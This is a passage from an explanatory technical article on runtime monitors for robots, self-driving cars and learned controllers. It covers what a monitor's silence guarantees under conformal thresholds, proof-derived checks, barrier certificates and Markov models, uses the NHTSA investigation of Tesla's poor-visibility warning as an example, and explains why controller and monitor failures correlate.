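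Robots can fail in familiar conditions and succeed in unfamiliar ones, as Xu and colleagues found in simulation. A robot assembling a frame from several parts failed in 23% of runs that started under familiar conditions. In a second task, a robot had to put a can into a bin, and the researchers simulated a bump that raised the camera by 10 centimetres during the run. The robot still succeeded 84% of the time. A monitor that perfectly detected unfamiliar conditions, and nothing else, would have missed all of those failures in the first task and raised a false alarm on all of the successes in the second.

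One reason these robots make errors on familiar inputs is that they choose their actions partly at random from a learned range, and sometimes choose poorly. A small error can also ruin a task. If a gripper closes a few millimetres off target, the image may be almost identical to that of a good grip, and an out-of-distribution detector would then give the two almost the same score.

Xu and colleagues partly get around this by computing the score throughout the run. When the robot drops a part, the scene stops resembling a successful demonstration and the score rises. In their examples, the alert comes as a square nut slips from the gripper, or as two arms drop a hammer while passing it between them. The monitor is reacting to the consequences of a wrong action. That may be soon enough for a towel, which the robot can fold again, but if a car steers towards an oncoming lorry, its monitor may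 detect nothing unfamiliar until it is too late to brake.

Monitors can also raise false alarms. A general-purpose robot meets new tasks all the time, and *SAFE* argues that a monitor should not treat each new task as a failure. Its predictor avoids this by training on failures directly, but it then has to recognise failures in tasks for which it has no examples.

### Thresholds that control only false alarms

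A monitor needs a threshold to turn its score into an alert. Both robot studies use conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives the threshold from past runs. Xu and colleagues collect successful runs and split them into two groups. They compute the first group's average score at each moment of the task. They then record the most that each run's score in the second group exceeds that average, and set a margin that 95% of these runs stay within. The threshold at each moment is the average plus the margin.

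If new runs resemble the ones used for this calculation, no more than about 5% of successful runs will trigger a false alarm. The method sets no such limit on missed alerts, because the calculation uses only successful runs. If most failed runs scored below the threshold, the monitor would miss most failures and still meet the limit on false alarms.

Even the guarantee about false alarms holds only if conditions stay the same. Xu and colleagues tested a two-armed robot in unfamiliar conditions. It had to fold a red towel that started out crumpled next to a blue spatula, and clean up a spill with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. The robot still succeeded in about half of the runs or more. But with thresholds set in familiar conditions, most of the scores they tested produced many more false alarms, in some cases on almost every successful run. The researchers suggest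 that even the successful runs were slow or jerky, so some may have deserved an alert.

They also tried setting the threshold from successful runs in the new conditions. This requires successes in each new environment before the monitor can be used there, and they had only 17 for the crumpled towel. If successes score higher in the new environment, the threshold rises, and failures that score between the old and new thresholds no longer trigger an alert.

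*SAFE* had the same difficulty when it set thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to new ones. On three of its five sets of tests, the predictor raised more false alarms than the method was supposed to allow. An operator who raises the threshold in response will get fewer alarms, but the monitor will miss more failures.

### How well the scores separate failures from successes

Xu and colleagues tested nine scores on four simulated tasks and two tasks with real robots. They measure accuracy by averaging the share of failures that the monitor catches and the share of successes on which it raises no alert. A monitor that never raises an alert, or that decides by coin toss, would get 50%. The best score in each setting reached an average accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These figures are optimistic because an operator would have to choose one score before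 knowing which would do best.

With miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, this average equals 1 − (m + f)/2, so 76% means the two error rates add up to 48 percentage points. If the monitor raises false alarms on 5% of successes, the rate its threshold is meant to allow, it misses 43% of failures. If the two rates are equal, each is 24%.

As explained earlier, silence multiplies the odds of failure by m/(1 − f). This factor is about 0.45 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, so a robot that fails in 20% of its runs would still fail in about 10% or 7% of the runs on which the monitor stays silent. By comparison, silence from the illustrative braking monitor, with both error rates at 1%, reduced the odds 99-fold.

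*SAFE* evaluates monitors by the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the alert threshold. This is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing. The researchers recorded 30 successful and 30 failed runs of a real robot arm on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. They set three tasks aside as new, trained the monitors on the rest, and repeated this with five different choices of tasks.

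| Score | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (lowest probability among the chosen outputs) | 54% | 49% |
| Random network distillation | 62% | 46% |
| logpZO | 64% | 52% |
| Distance to the nearest stored examples | 80% | 60% |
| *SAFE*, simpler version | 87% | 64% |

On new tasks, the confidence score was no better than guessing, and neither were random network distillation and logpZO. Those two scores had done best for Xu and colleagues, but that study tested each robot on a single task, and *SAFE* adapted both methods to learn from failures too. *SAFE*'s own predictor did best, at 64%, but in more than a third of pairs it scored the successful run as at least as dangerous as the failed one. Its lead over the distance score on new tasks is also smaller than the typical variation between choices of tasks.

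The decline makes the monitor least informative on new tasks, where these robots fail most often. According to *SAFE*, they succeed on up to 80 or 90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30 to 60% at new ones. The researchers suspect that failures in their real-robot tasks were too varied to leave a common pattern in the robot's internal features. In simulation, where failures were more alike, the predictor averaged 78% on new tasks. Both studies date from 2025, and newer robots may fail in different ways, so operators would need to repeat these measurements on their own robots.

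### Alerts that come after the last useful moment

A test that only checks whether the monitor ever raised an alert can give a perfect score to a monitor whose alert came too late to be useful. Xu and colleagues compared the time of the alert with the time a successful run normally takes. One method they tested, STAC, has the robot generate 256 plans at every step and compares them with the plans from the previous step. STAC adds up the differences and alerts when the total crosses a fixed threshold. The threshold is based on the totals from successful runs, so a failing run may have to continue for a long time before its total exceeds it.

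The table gives average times in simulation steps under familiar conditions, with the fixed threshold and with one that changes during the run.

| Task | Normal time to finish | STAC alert, fixed threshold | STAC alert, changing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a square nut on a peg | 151 | 352 | 119 |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 469 | 655 | 313 |
| Assemble a frame | 480 | 662 | 295 |
| Put a can in a bin | 116 | 384 | 306 |

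With the fixed threshold, the average alert came after a successful robot would have finished, so a simple timer that went off when the task overran could have raised the alarm sooner. The changing threshold made alerts earlier on every task, but on the can task they still came far too late. The changing threshold also worsened one of the study's accuracy measures in three of eight cases across familiar and altered conditions.

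Computing time adds to the delay. STAC needed 1.45 seconds per step on the researchers' hardware, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO. The researchers considered STAC too slow to include in the tests on real robots. In the car example, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 29 metres in 1.45 seconds, almost the whole distance at which the alert was due.

Elapsed time can also make a monitor look better than it is. In one simulator that *SAFE* used, a run ended as soon as the robot succeeded but continued to the time limit if it failed. A monitor that only counted seconds would have distinguished successful runs from failed ones perfectly. *SAFE* therefore compared all runs of a task at the same, shorter length.

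People watched videos of failed runs and marked when they would have taken over, which provided a standard for judging whether alerts came in time. In one set of simulated tasks, the predictor flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step, long before people saw anything wrong. Such an early alert would leave plenty of time to act, but hardly anything can have gone wrong by then, so the score probably reflects how difficult the task or starting position looked rather than a mistake by the robot.

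In other tests, people marked many failures only at the very end, because the robot had been doing well and ran out of time. *SAFE* suggests that monitors have trouble with these failures too. On the real robot, the examples of correct alerts came after the arm had frozen or an object had slipped out of the gripper. Whether such a late alert counts as missed depends on what the fallback can still do, since it can pick up a dropped ball but can't undo a collision.

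### Tesla's warning for poor visibility

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether a monitor in Tesla's cars alerts too late or not at all. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and accelerates using cameras alone, while the driver must stay attentive and ready to take over. Tesla introduced a "degradation detection system" in mid-2021, when it began phasing out radar. The system is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras, and to warn the driver. Poor visibility places a demand on this monitor, and the driver is the fallback.

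NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 based on four crash reports. In one of the crashes, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. By then it had counted nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The investigation grew from about 2.4 million vehicles to 3.2 million.

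NHTSA says that in the crashes it has reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in which the system did not detect similar conditions or gave too little warning. In each of those, the driving software had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

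NHTSA has not concluded that this is a safety defect. In the text, it refers to an "alleged defect" and writes that the incident data "raise concerns". The agency's form describes the problem as a "failure" of the detection system, but that field gives the subject of the investigation, not its findings. The agency also has not established that a timely alert would have prevented each crash.

Tesla began to develop an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened in November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, which suggests that it would have made no difference in the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and was concerned that the updated system might fail in the same way. It planned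 to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

These figures can't be used to calculate a miss rate. NHTSA collected crashes, so the data exclude drives on which the system warned someone in time and drives on which it stayed silent in fog and nothing happened. The crash count may itself be too low, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently. It is also unclear from the documents why the alerts were missing or late. Several causes are possible, and each would need a different repair. The camera images may have contained too little information, the score may have failed to distinguish glare from normal light, or Tesla may have set the threshold high to spare drivers false alarms.

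NHTSA is also investigating the form of the alert. According to Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, the agency asked Tesla to justify, by 12 August 2026, changing its "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removing the sound. A quieter warning annoys drivers less but is easier to overlook, and an alert that the driver does not notice in time counts as missed. The agency also asked for the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Its contents are not public, and the title alone does not prove that Tesla considered removing the radar a mistake.

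The engineering analysis was still under way in October 2026, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* discussed it in connection with a new crash. On the night of 13 October, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged. The investigators had not confirmed that the system was active, and nobody had established that poor visibility contributed to the crash.

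## What silence guarantees for each kind of monitor

A monitor's silence supports different conclusions depending on whether the monitor uses a logical rule, a check derived from a safety proof or a threshold on a learned score to decide when to alert. The guarantees below all assume that the monitor is running, receives its inputs and can deliver its alert.

### Rules with three verdicts

Some monitors check a formula in temporal logic, like the rule about pedestrians that Yang and Wang tested. Whether such a formula is true often depends on events that have not happened yet, so engineers commonly use three verdicts. "Satisfied" means the rule will hold however the recording continues, "violated" means it will fail however the recording continues, and "inconclusive" means it could still hold or fail.

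Suppose the rule is that a car must not touch the vehicle ahead at any time in the next five seconds. The car drives at 20 metres per second and measures the distance once a second. In one case the lorry ahead has stopped, and in the other it is moving at the same speed as the car.

| Time | Stopped lorry: distance | Verdict | Moving lorry: distance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 65 m | Inconclusive | 65 m | Inconclusive |
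| 1 s | 45 m | Inconclusive | 65 m | Inconclusive |
| 2 s | 25 m | Inconclusive | 65 m | Inconclusive |
| 3 s | 5 m | Inconclusive | 65 m | Inconclusive |
| 4 s | 0 m | Violated | 65 m | Inconclusive |
| 5 s | 0 m | Violated | 65 m | Satisfied |

For the first three seconds, both cars get the same inconclusive verdict. But the first car needs 31 metres to stop, so after two seconds it can no longer avoid the lorry by braking. The verdict is still inconclusive then because the logic allows any continuation, including one in which the lorry drives off. If the monitor alerts only on "violated", its silence means no crash has happened yet. The second car's "satisfied" verdict is no more useful as a warning, because it comes when the five seconds are over.

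The braking monitor's rule avoids this by requiring at least 31 metres at this speed. But with one measurement a second, the monitor measures 45 metres and then 25, so its alert comes 6 metres too late. The threshold has to be 51 metres to allow for the 20 metres the car covers between measurements. Measuring more often would reduce this extra margin.

Some rules can never produce an alert. A monitor for "after a fault, the robot eventually reaches a safe position" never finds a violation, because the robot could still get there later. The monitor's silence is therefore no evidence that the robot will reach safety. A deadline solves this, and the logic described in *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems* gives every such requirement a first and last time step. The monitor, R2U2, can then reach a verdict on any rule after a limited wait. But if the deadline is ten seconds,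 the monitor may be silent for ten seconds while the robot fails.

Silence can support a stronger conclusion if the monitor checks that the system can still return to safety, instead of waiting for a violation. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes a mechanism that runs a simulation at every time step to search for commands that would bring the system back to a region where a backup controller can keep it safe. If the mechanism finds such a sequence, it stores it and lets the main controller continue. If it finds none, it carries out the last stored sequence and then hands control to the backup. As long as this monitor is silent, a simulated route to safety exists from the present state. The paper proves that the method keeps a system safe for all time if the system has no randomness and starts in the right region. The proof requires the simulation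 to match the real system and to finish within the time step.

### Monitors derived from a proof

Engineers can sometimes prove that a model of a system is safe, but the real system may not behave like the model. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, addressed this with a monitor that they derive from the proof itself. The proof has the form

A → [α*]S.

Here α is a small program that describes the commands the controller may give in one cycle of operation and the motion that can follow. The star means the cycle repeats any number of times. The formula means that if the system starts in condition A, every state it can reach lies in the safe set S.

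During operation, the monitor checks whether α could have led from the previous measurement to the current one. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) gives an example with a quantity x that changes at the rate x² + x. A measurement of 2 followed by 3 fits this model, but 2 followed by 1 does not, because the rate is positive at 2 and x can only grow from there. Working this out for a real vehicle could take too long while it is moving, so a theorem prover does most of the computation in advance. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which studies a safety model for self-driving cars, explains that the prover reduces the question to an arithmetic formula, so the monitor only has to insert the measured values.

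*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses two such checks to supervise a controller that learns by trial and error. A controller monitor tests whether the proof allows a command. A model monitor tests whether the physical world behaves as the model predicts. The model monitor is the main difference from the ordinary Simplex arrangement, which, according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), covers only the safety of the controls.

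If the system started in condition A and every step so far has passed, the current state is reachable in the model, and the proof shows that it is in the safe set. This is a much stronger conclusion than "no violation so far". The guarantee extends to the next cycle only if the command passes the controller monitor and the physical world continues to fit the model.

The model monitor can test only the behaviour that occurs. Suppose the proof for the car assumes that braking slows it by at least 8 metres per second every second, but on a wet road braking slows it by only 4. While the car cruises, no measurement contradicts the assumption, so the monitor stays silent. When the car brakes from 20 metres per second, its speed after a tenth of a second should be 19.2 or less. It is 19.6, so the monitor alerts. By then the car is already braking as hard as it can, so the alert can't shorten the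 stopping distance.

Sensing error breaks the implication more directly, because the proof is about the true state of the car but the monitor compares measurements. Suppose the radar adds 10 metres to every distance. As the car approaches the stopped lorry, the radar reports 41 metres and, a tenth of a second later, 39. The car should have covered 2 metres in that time, so the readings fit the model exactly. But the true distances are 31 and 29 metres, and the car should already have started to brake. If it waits until the radar reports 31 metres, it will hit the lorry at about 45 km/h.

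If random errors can put each reading off by half a metre, a true change of 2 metres can look like anything from 1 to 3. A monitor that requires an exact fit will alert constantly, but one that allows a metre of deviation may not alert when a lorry is reversing towards the car at 10 metres per second.

If engineers know how large the errors can be, the monitor can account for every state that the measurements allow. Lan's *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems* computes a lower and an upper bound on the true state and tests the method in simulation, partly on an adaptive cruise control. In the radar example, a monitor that allowed for errors of up to 10 metres would brake at a reading of 41. Its silence would then imply that the lorry is far enough away, even if it is as close as the error allows. The car would often brake earlier than necessary, and the margin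 would not help if mud kept the radar from detecting the lorry at all.

Software errors can also prevent the proof from holding for the actual car. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the proof to the program that runs on the machine and reports tests on robot hardware. The main thing left to trust is the model of the physical environment, which the monitors check during operation.

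When a monitor can't determine whether an assumption holds, it can estimate the probability that it does. Ruchkin and colleagues propose a confidence monitor of this kind for each assumption of a proof, and a way to combine their estimates. If two assumptions each have a 95% probability of holding, the probability that both hold is at least 90%, whether or not they are related. With ten such assumptions, the same reasoning guarantees only 50%, so a proof with many uncertain assumptions supports little confidence even when each one is likely to hold.

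### Bounds on false alarms and bounds on misses

Learned controllers often have no rule or model for a monitor to check. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) distinguishes systems with a clear safety specification from those for which engineers have only samples. In the second case, the monitor has to predict from past samples whether the current input is safe, so its guarantee is statistical. Whether that guarantee covers false alarms or missed alerts depends on which samples the engineers used to set the threshold.

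Conformal calibration, the method in the robot studies of the last section, can be done by hand with a few runs. Suppose that nine successful runs had these highest scores:

1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.0, 2.3, 2.7, 3.0, 3.6.

The engineers set the monitor to alert when a score exceeds 3.6, the highest score from their nine successful runs. Suppose a tenth successful run arrives under the same conditions. Before anyone looks at the scores, each of the ten runs is equally likely to have the highest one, so the chance that the new run causes a false alarm is one in ten. This is true regardless of how the scores are distributed or how good the score is. Limiting the false alarm rate to 5% would take 19 runs instead of nine. Collecting more video frames from the same nine runs wouldn't help, because those frames resemble each other too closely to count as separate examples. The 10% is also an average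 over all the sets of nine runs the engineers might have collected, and an unlucky set can give a higher rate.

Now suppose that nine failed runs had the scores

1.8, 2.5, 2.9, 3.4, 4.1, 4.4, 5.0, 5.2, 6.0.

The monitor misses the first four, which the guarantee allows. Silence multiplies the odds of danger by m/(1 − f), where m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. If engineers know only that f is at most 10%, this factor can be anything from 0 to 1.11, so silence might rule out danger entirely or make it slightly more likely.

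To limit misses, engineers can apply the same argument to the failed runs. If the monitor alerts at any score of 1.8 or more, a new failure of the same kind has at most a one in ten chance of scoring below all nine earlier ones. This requires examples of failure, which is a problem when the failure is a crash. The lower threshold would also cause false alarms on six of the nine successful runs. With a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of two in three, silence reduces the odds of danger to 30% of their earlier value, but only a third of successful runs would finish without an alert. At the extreme, *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* notes that a monitor that warns about every input makes the network safe but useless.

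Both guarantees require future runs to resemble the calibration runs. New conditions can bring many more false alarms, as in the robot studies, and operators will notice those. But a new kind of failure will go unnoticed if it produces scores below 1.8.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) puts a number on the second problem. It bounds the chance that the monitor misses a perception fault by

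P(miss) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV.

In this formula, δ is the designers' target miss rate and n is the number of calibration examples. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the faults met in operation differ from those used for calibration. It is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two, so it runs from 0 to 1. With δ at 5% and 99 examples, the bound is 6% as long as nothing changes. If one fault in ten is of a kind absent from calibration and the others are as before, TV is 10% and the bound rises to 16%. Collecting more examples of the old faults won't remove the added 10 points. Engineers usually can't calculate TV because they would need data on faults they haven't met, so the formula is useful mainly for showing how quickly a small change in conditions outweighs careful calibration.

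### Evidence that builds up along a run

A learned controller can also come with a learned argument for its own safety. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, published a way of checking such an argument during operation in October 2026. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state x of the system. It has to meet three conditions:

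- B(x) is never negative.
- B(x) is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set.
- From any state, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its value now.

If all three hold, a system that starts at x₀ stays in the safe set forever with probability at least 1 − B(x₀). For example, if B starts at 0.05 and never rises on average, it can reach 1 on at most 5% of runs, because otherwise its average would exceed 0.05.

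Engineers can build the first two conditions into a neural network's output. The third depends on how the system behaves, and a network trained on samples may violate it, either from the start or after conditions change. Two earlier methods also check learned certificates during operation. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger) uses the violations that a monitor finds to repair both the certificate and the controller. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) verifies the certificate only for the region that the system might reach soon, so silence covers a limited time ahead. Cao and colleagues consider systems that behave partly at random, where a single rise in B doesn't prove a violation because the third condition concerns only the average.

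This monitor treats each step as a bet against the certificate. It starts with one unit of evidence, M = 1. It sets a stake λ before each step, then multiplies M by 1 + λδ after the step, where δ is the change in B. M grows when B rises and shrinks when B falls. If the certificate is valid, M does not grow on average, whatever the stakes. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that M ever reaches 1/α to α. The monitor alerts when M reaches 1/α, which is 10 for a false-alarm limit of 10%. "Anytime-valid" means that this limit holds however often the monitor checks M and whenever it stops.

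The simplest stake is 1/B, which makes the evidence equal to the current value of B divided by its starting value. If B starts at 0.05, the monitor alerts when B reaches 0.5. But if B starts at 0.2 and rises steadily to 1, where the safe set may end, the evidence reaches only 5. The system can then leave the safe set without an alert. This doesn't refute the certificate, which allowed a 20% chance of leaving. If B only rises, no permitted stake gives more evidence, because the stake may not exceed 1/B.

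Cao and colleagues use a stake that adapts to recent changes and drops to zero while B is mostly falling, so that the monitor doesn't lose evidence during the fall. In one test, they disturbed a simulated oscillator so that its certificate became invalid. With the constant threshold and α at 5%, the monitor raised alarms on more than 5% of runs from 82% of the starting states when it used the adaptive stake, compared with 18% of the starting states when it used the simple stake.

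They also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model. The arm had three tasks: opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. The arm counted as unsafe if it left a box-shaped workspace. Four of the six faults they introduced turned the arm's movements in the wrong direction, and the other two pushed its hand with a constant force. They ran each fault from ten starting positions per task, which made 180 faulty runs. When the monitor alerted, the robot stopped moving and locked its joints.

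The stop reduced the number of runs in which the arm left the workspace from 83 of 180 to 19. The monitor raised no alarm in 30 runs without a fault. The arm completed its task in 12 of the faulty runs without the stop and 10 with it, so the stop did not help the arm complete more tasks.

The result depends on how the alarm threshold changes during a run. For the robot, the researchers lowered the threshold at the start of each run to catch faults early, which raised the limit on the false alarm rate from 10% to about 27%. The arm left the workspace in 40 runs with a constant threshold and the 10% limit, and in 65 runs with a threshold that started high and came down. The absence of false alarms in 30 runs is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

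The monitor received 134 exact values from the simulator, including the positions of the objects. A real robot would have to estimate many of these values using cameras and software, and the errors described for ModelPlex would affect this monitor too.

In some runs that the stop did not save, the arm left the workspace in 35 to 39 steps, or just under two seconds, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence to alert. In another of the paper's tests, the certificate was invalid from the start, but the evidence took about 300 steps to reach the threshold. When the researchers ended the runs after 100 steps, the monitor never alerted. Its silence at step 100 was therefore uninformative, because it would also have been silent if the certificate had been valid. The evidence resets to 1 at the start of every run, so silence during the first steps is always uninformative.

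Even later silence does not imply that the system is safe, because the guarantee limits false alarms. Silence means only that the evidence against the certificate has not reached the threshold. Cao and colleagues state that the system may move towards danger without an alert if its behaviour remains statistically consistent with the certificate. An alarm can also occur without danger. On the disturbed oscillator, the monitor alerted in 47% of runs, and the system did not leave the safe set in any of them.

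### Monitors that estimate the risk

A monitor with a probabilistic model of the system can calculate the chance of danger directly. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, consider an autonomous aircraft approaching a runway with vehicles on the ground. Its cameras don't give it the vehicles' exact positions. A hidden Markov model describes this situation with states that the monitor can't observe, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the probabilities of each observation in each state. From a series of observations, the monitor can calculate the probability that the aircraft will come too close to a vehicle within a fixed number of steps, and it alerts if that probability exceeds a threshold.

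The result is only as accurate as the probabilities, which engineers have to estimate from data. Skurka and colleagues therefore use an interval hidden Markov model, which gives a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each transition. Their monitor reports the highest risk that any model within these limits would give.

Suppose the chance that a truck waiting beside the runway will drive onto it during a landing is between 1% and 4%. The camera reports the truck as stationary 10% of the time when it is about to enter the runway and 90% of the time when it is not. After the camera reports a stationary truck, the risk that it will enter is 0.11% if the initial risk was 1%, and 0.46% if it was 4%. The monitor uses the higher figure, 0.46%, which is below its alert threshold of 1%, so it stays silent.

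When this monitor is silent, the probability of a violation within the chosen number of steps is at most 1% if the real system lies within the intervals. Calibration with failed runs limits how often a monitor misses danger, but users still need to know how common danger is before they can interpret its silence. The hidden Markov model already contains that information. The threshold is also the level of risk the designers accept, and 1% would allow one violation in every hundred silent landings, which is far too many for an airline.

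If building work makes the truck enter the runway in 20% of landings, the risk after the same camera report is 2.7%, but the monitor still calculates 0.46% and stays silent. Skurka and colleagues learn the intervals from simulated runs and refine them where tests show that the monitor is too uncertain. They prove that the model converges to the best one as the refinements continue, but the simulation has to represent the real airport. They also assume that engineers know all the states and possible transitions. Widening the intervals can't account for a transition missing from the model, such as a truck crossing the grass.

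Feng, An and Xu combine this approach with barrier functions in *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions*. They use observations made during operation to estimate the probability that a system with random behaviour will stay safe.

### The monitor as an imperfect sensor

The last approach uses only the monitor's measured performance, not how it works. According to Al-Eryani, a 2026 paper by Kaczmarek in the journal *Neurocomputing* treats the monitor as a sensor with a measured miss rate, false-alarm rate and spread of delays. It uses these measurements to derive a limit on the risk of failure over a fixed period. Al-Eryani considers this limit the strongest existing guarantee for a monitor that makes errors.

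A simplified version shows how the quantities combine. Let r be the number of demands per hour, T the number of hours, m the chance that the monitor misses a demand, and ℓ the chance that it detects the danger too late. If the fallback works whenever the alert comes in time, then

P(harm within T hours) ≤ rT(m + ℓ).

With one demand every 100 hours, a miss rate m of 1% and a late alert rate ℓ of another 2% of demands, the risk over 100 hours is at most 3%. Late alerts account for two thirds of this limit, so halving them would lower it as much as eliminating the misses. Engineers can account for the chance q that the monitor is dead by replacing m + ℓ with q + (1 − q)(m + ℓ). If q is 5%, the limit rises from 3% to almost 8%.

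The formula works for any monitor, including a learned one that nobody can analyse, but it requires the rates measured in tests to hold in operation. They won't if the tests used clear weather and most demands occur in fog. Al-Eryani's main objection is that an attacker who controls some of the measurements can produce misses on purpose, so no measured rate applies.

The limit covers the whole period, whether or not the monitor alerts. To interpret a particular silence, users still need Bayes' rule and the share of hours that are dangerous.

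| Type of monitor | What follows from silence | Assumption likely to fail first |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in temporal logic | The rule is not yet certain to fail | The rule fails early enough for the fallback to help |
| Search for a recovery route | A simulated route to safety exists from the present state | The simulation matches the real system |
| Check derived from a proof (ModelPlex) | Every step so far fits the model, so the present state is in the safe set | The measurements match the true state |
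| Threshold set from successful runs | Nothing definite about danger, since only false alarms have a limit | Failures score higher than successes |
| Threshold set from failed runs | Danger is less likely than before, if false alarms are also limited | New failures resemble the old ones |
| Anytime-valid check of a barrier certificate | The evidence against the certificate has not reached the threshold | The run has lasted long enough for evidence to build up |
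| Interval hidden Markov model | The risk over the next few steps is below the threshold | The real system lies within the intervals |
| Monitor treated as a sensor | Danger is less likely, by an amount that depends on the measured error rates | The rates measured in tests hold in operation |

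## Failures shared by controller and monitor

The risk limit at the end of the last section uses a single miss rate, which engineers would measure by testing the monitor on a collection of dangerous situations. In operation, the controller's mistakes largely determine which dangerous situations occur, so a monitor that catches 99% of the test cases may catch far fewer of the situations the controller gets into.

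### Why multiplying the two rates gives the wrong answer

Suppose, using invented figures, that cars with a neural network and a braking monitor meet an obstacle a million times, 100,000 of them in fog. The network fails to brake in 10% of the foggy encounters and 1% of the clear ones. The monitor also misses 10% of dangers in fog and 1% in clear weather.

| | Encounters | Network fails to brake | Monitor also misses |
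|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Clear | 900,000 | 9,000 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 19,000 | 1,090 |

Over all encounters, the network and the monitor each have an error rate of 1.9%. Multiplying the two rates gives an expected 361 crashes, but there are 1,090, three times as many. More than half of the network's failures happen in fog, where the monitor performs worst. The monitor misses 1,090 of the network's 19,000 failures, or 5.7%.

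The correct calculation treats each type of situation separately. Let r_i be the rate at which this controller creates situations of type i that end in an accident unless the monitor prevents it, and let m_i be the chance that the monitor fails to prevent it. Then

accident rate = Σ r_i m_i = r × Σ (r_i / r) m_i,

where r is the sum of all the r_i. The last sum is the conditional miss rate. It averages the monitor's miss rates, weighted by how often this controller creates each type of situation, and it equals one minus the coverage.

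In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) equivalently express the chance that both fail as the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the two rates rise and fall together across situations. In the example, the product is 0.000361 and the covariance is 0.000729, so the covariance accounts for two thirds of the crashes.

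The covariance can also be negative. A monitor that missed 1% of dangers in fog and 2% in clear weather would have the same average miss rate of 1.9% but leave only 280 crashes. Engineers comparing the two monitors by average miss rate would see no difference, although one allows almost four times as many crashes as the other.

Some assessors estimate both rates cautiously and multiply them anyway, hoping that the caution makes up for any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe this informal approach and try to make it more rigorous. In the fog example, assessors would have to raise each rate from 1.9% to 3.3% to get the right answer, and they could not know that without measuring the dependence.

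Retraining the network changes the r_i even if nobody touches the monitor. Suppose an update cuts the network's failures in clear weather from 9,000 to 900 but raises those in fog from 10,000 to 11,000. The network now fails 37% less often, but the monitor still misses 1% of failures in clear weather and 10% of those in fog, so crashes rise from 1,090 to 1,109. An update that only removed failures could not make the cars less safe, though it might help much less than its developers expect.

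### Why separately built systems fail together

Engineers might build the monitor separately from the controller in the hope that their failures will be independent. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested the same hope for ordinary software, using 27 versions of one program that programmers had written independently. They wanted to know whether a system could run several versions at once and take the majority answer, which helps only if the versions rarely fail together.

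Each version went through a million tests, according to Ganssle, who edits *The Embedded Muse*. The programs were extremely reliable individually, but Knight and Leveson found that several failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. They rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. A later explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. If one program fails, the input was probably difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too.

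Separate versions can still be worth having. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the average benefit in such experiments can be considerable. They also note that Airbus flight controls with diverse software had apparently suffered no critical failure by 2012. But engineers can't calculate the benefit for a particular system by multiplying failure rates. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need.

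A controller and its monitor do different jobs, so they should have less in common than 27 versions of one program. They can still fail together for several reasons:

- They may use the same sensor. If mud covers a radar that serves both, the network doesn't brake and the monitor doesn't alert. The software that cleans up sensor data can have the same effect. Littlewood and Rushby cite an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008, which resulted from a poor method of removing spikes from angle-of-attack data.
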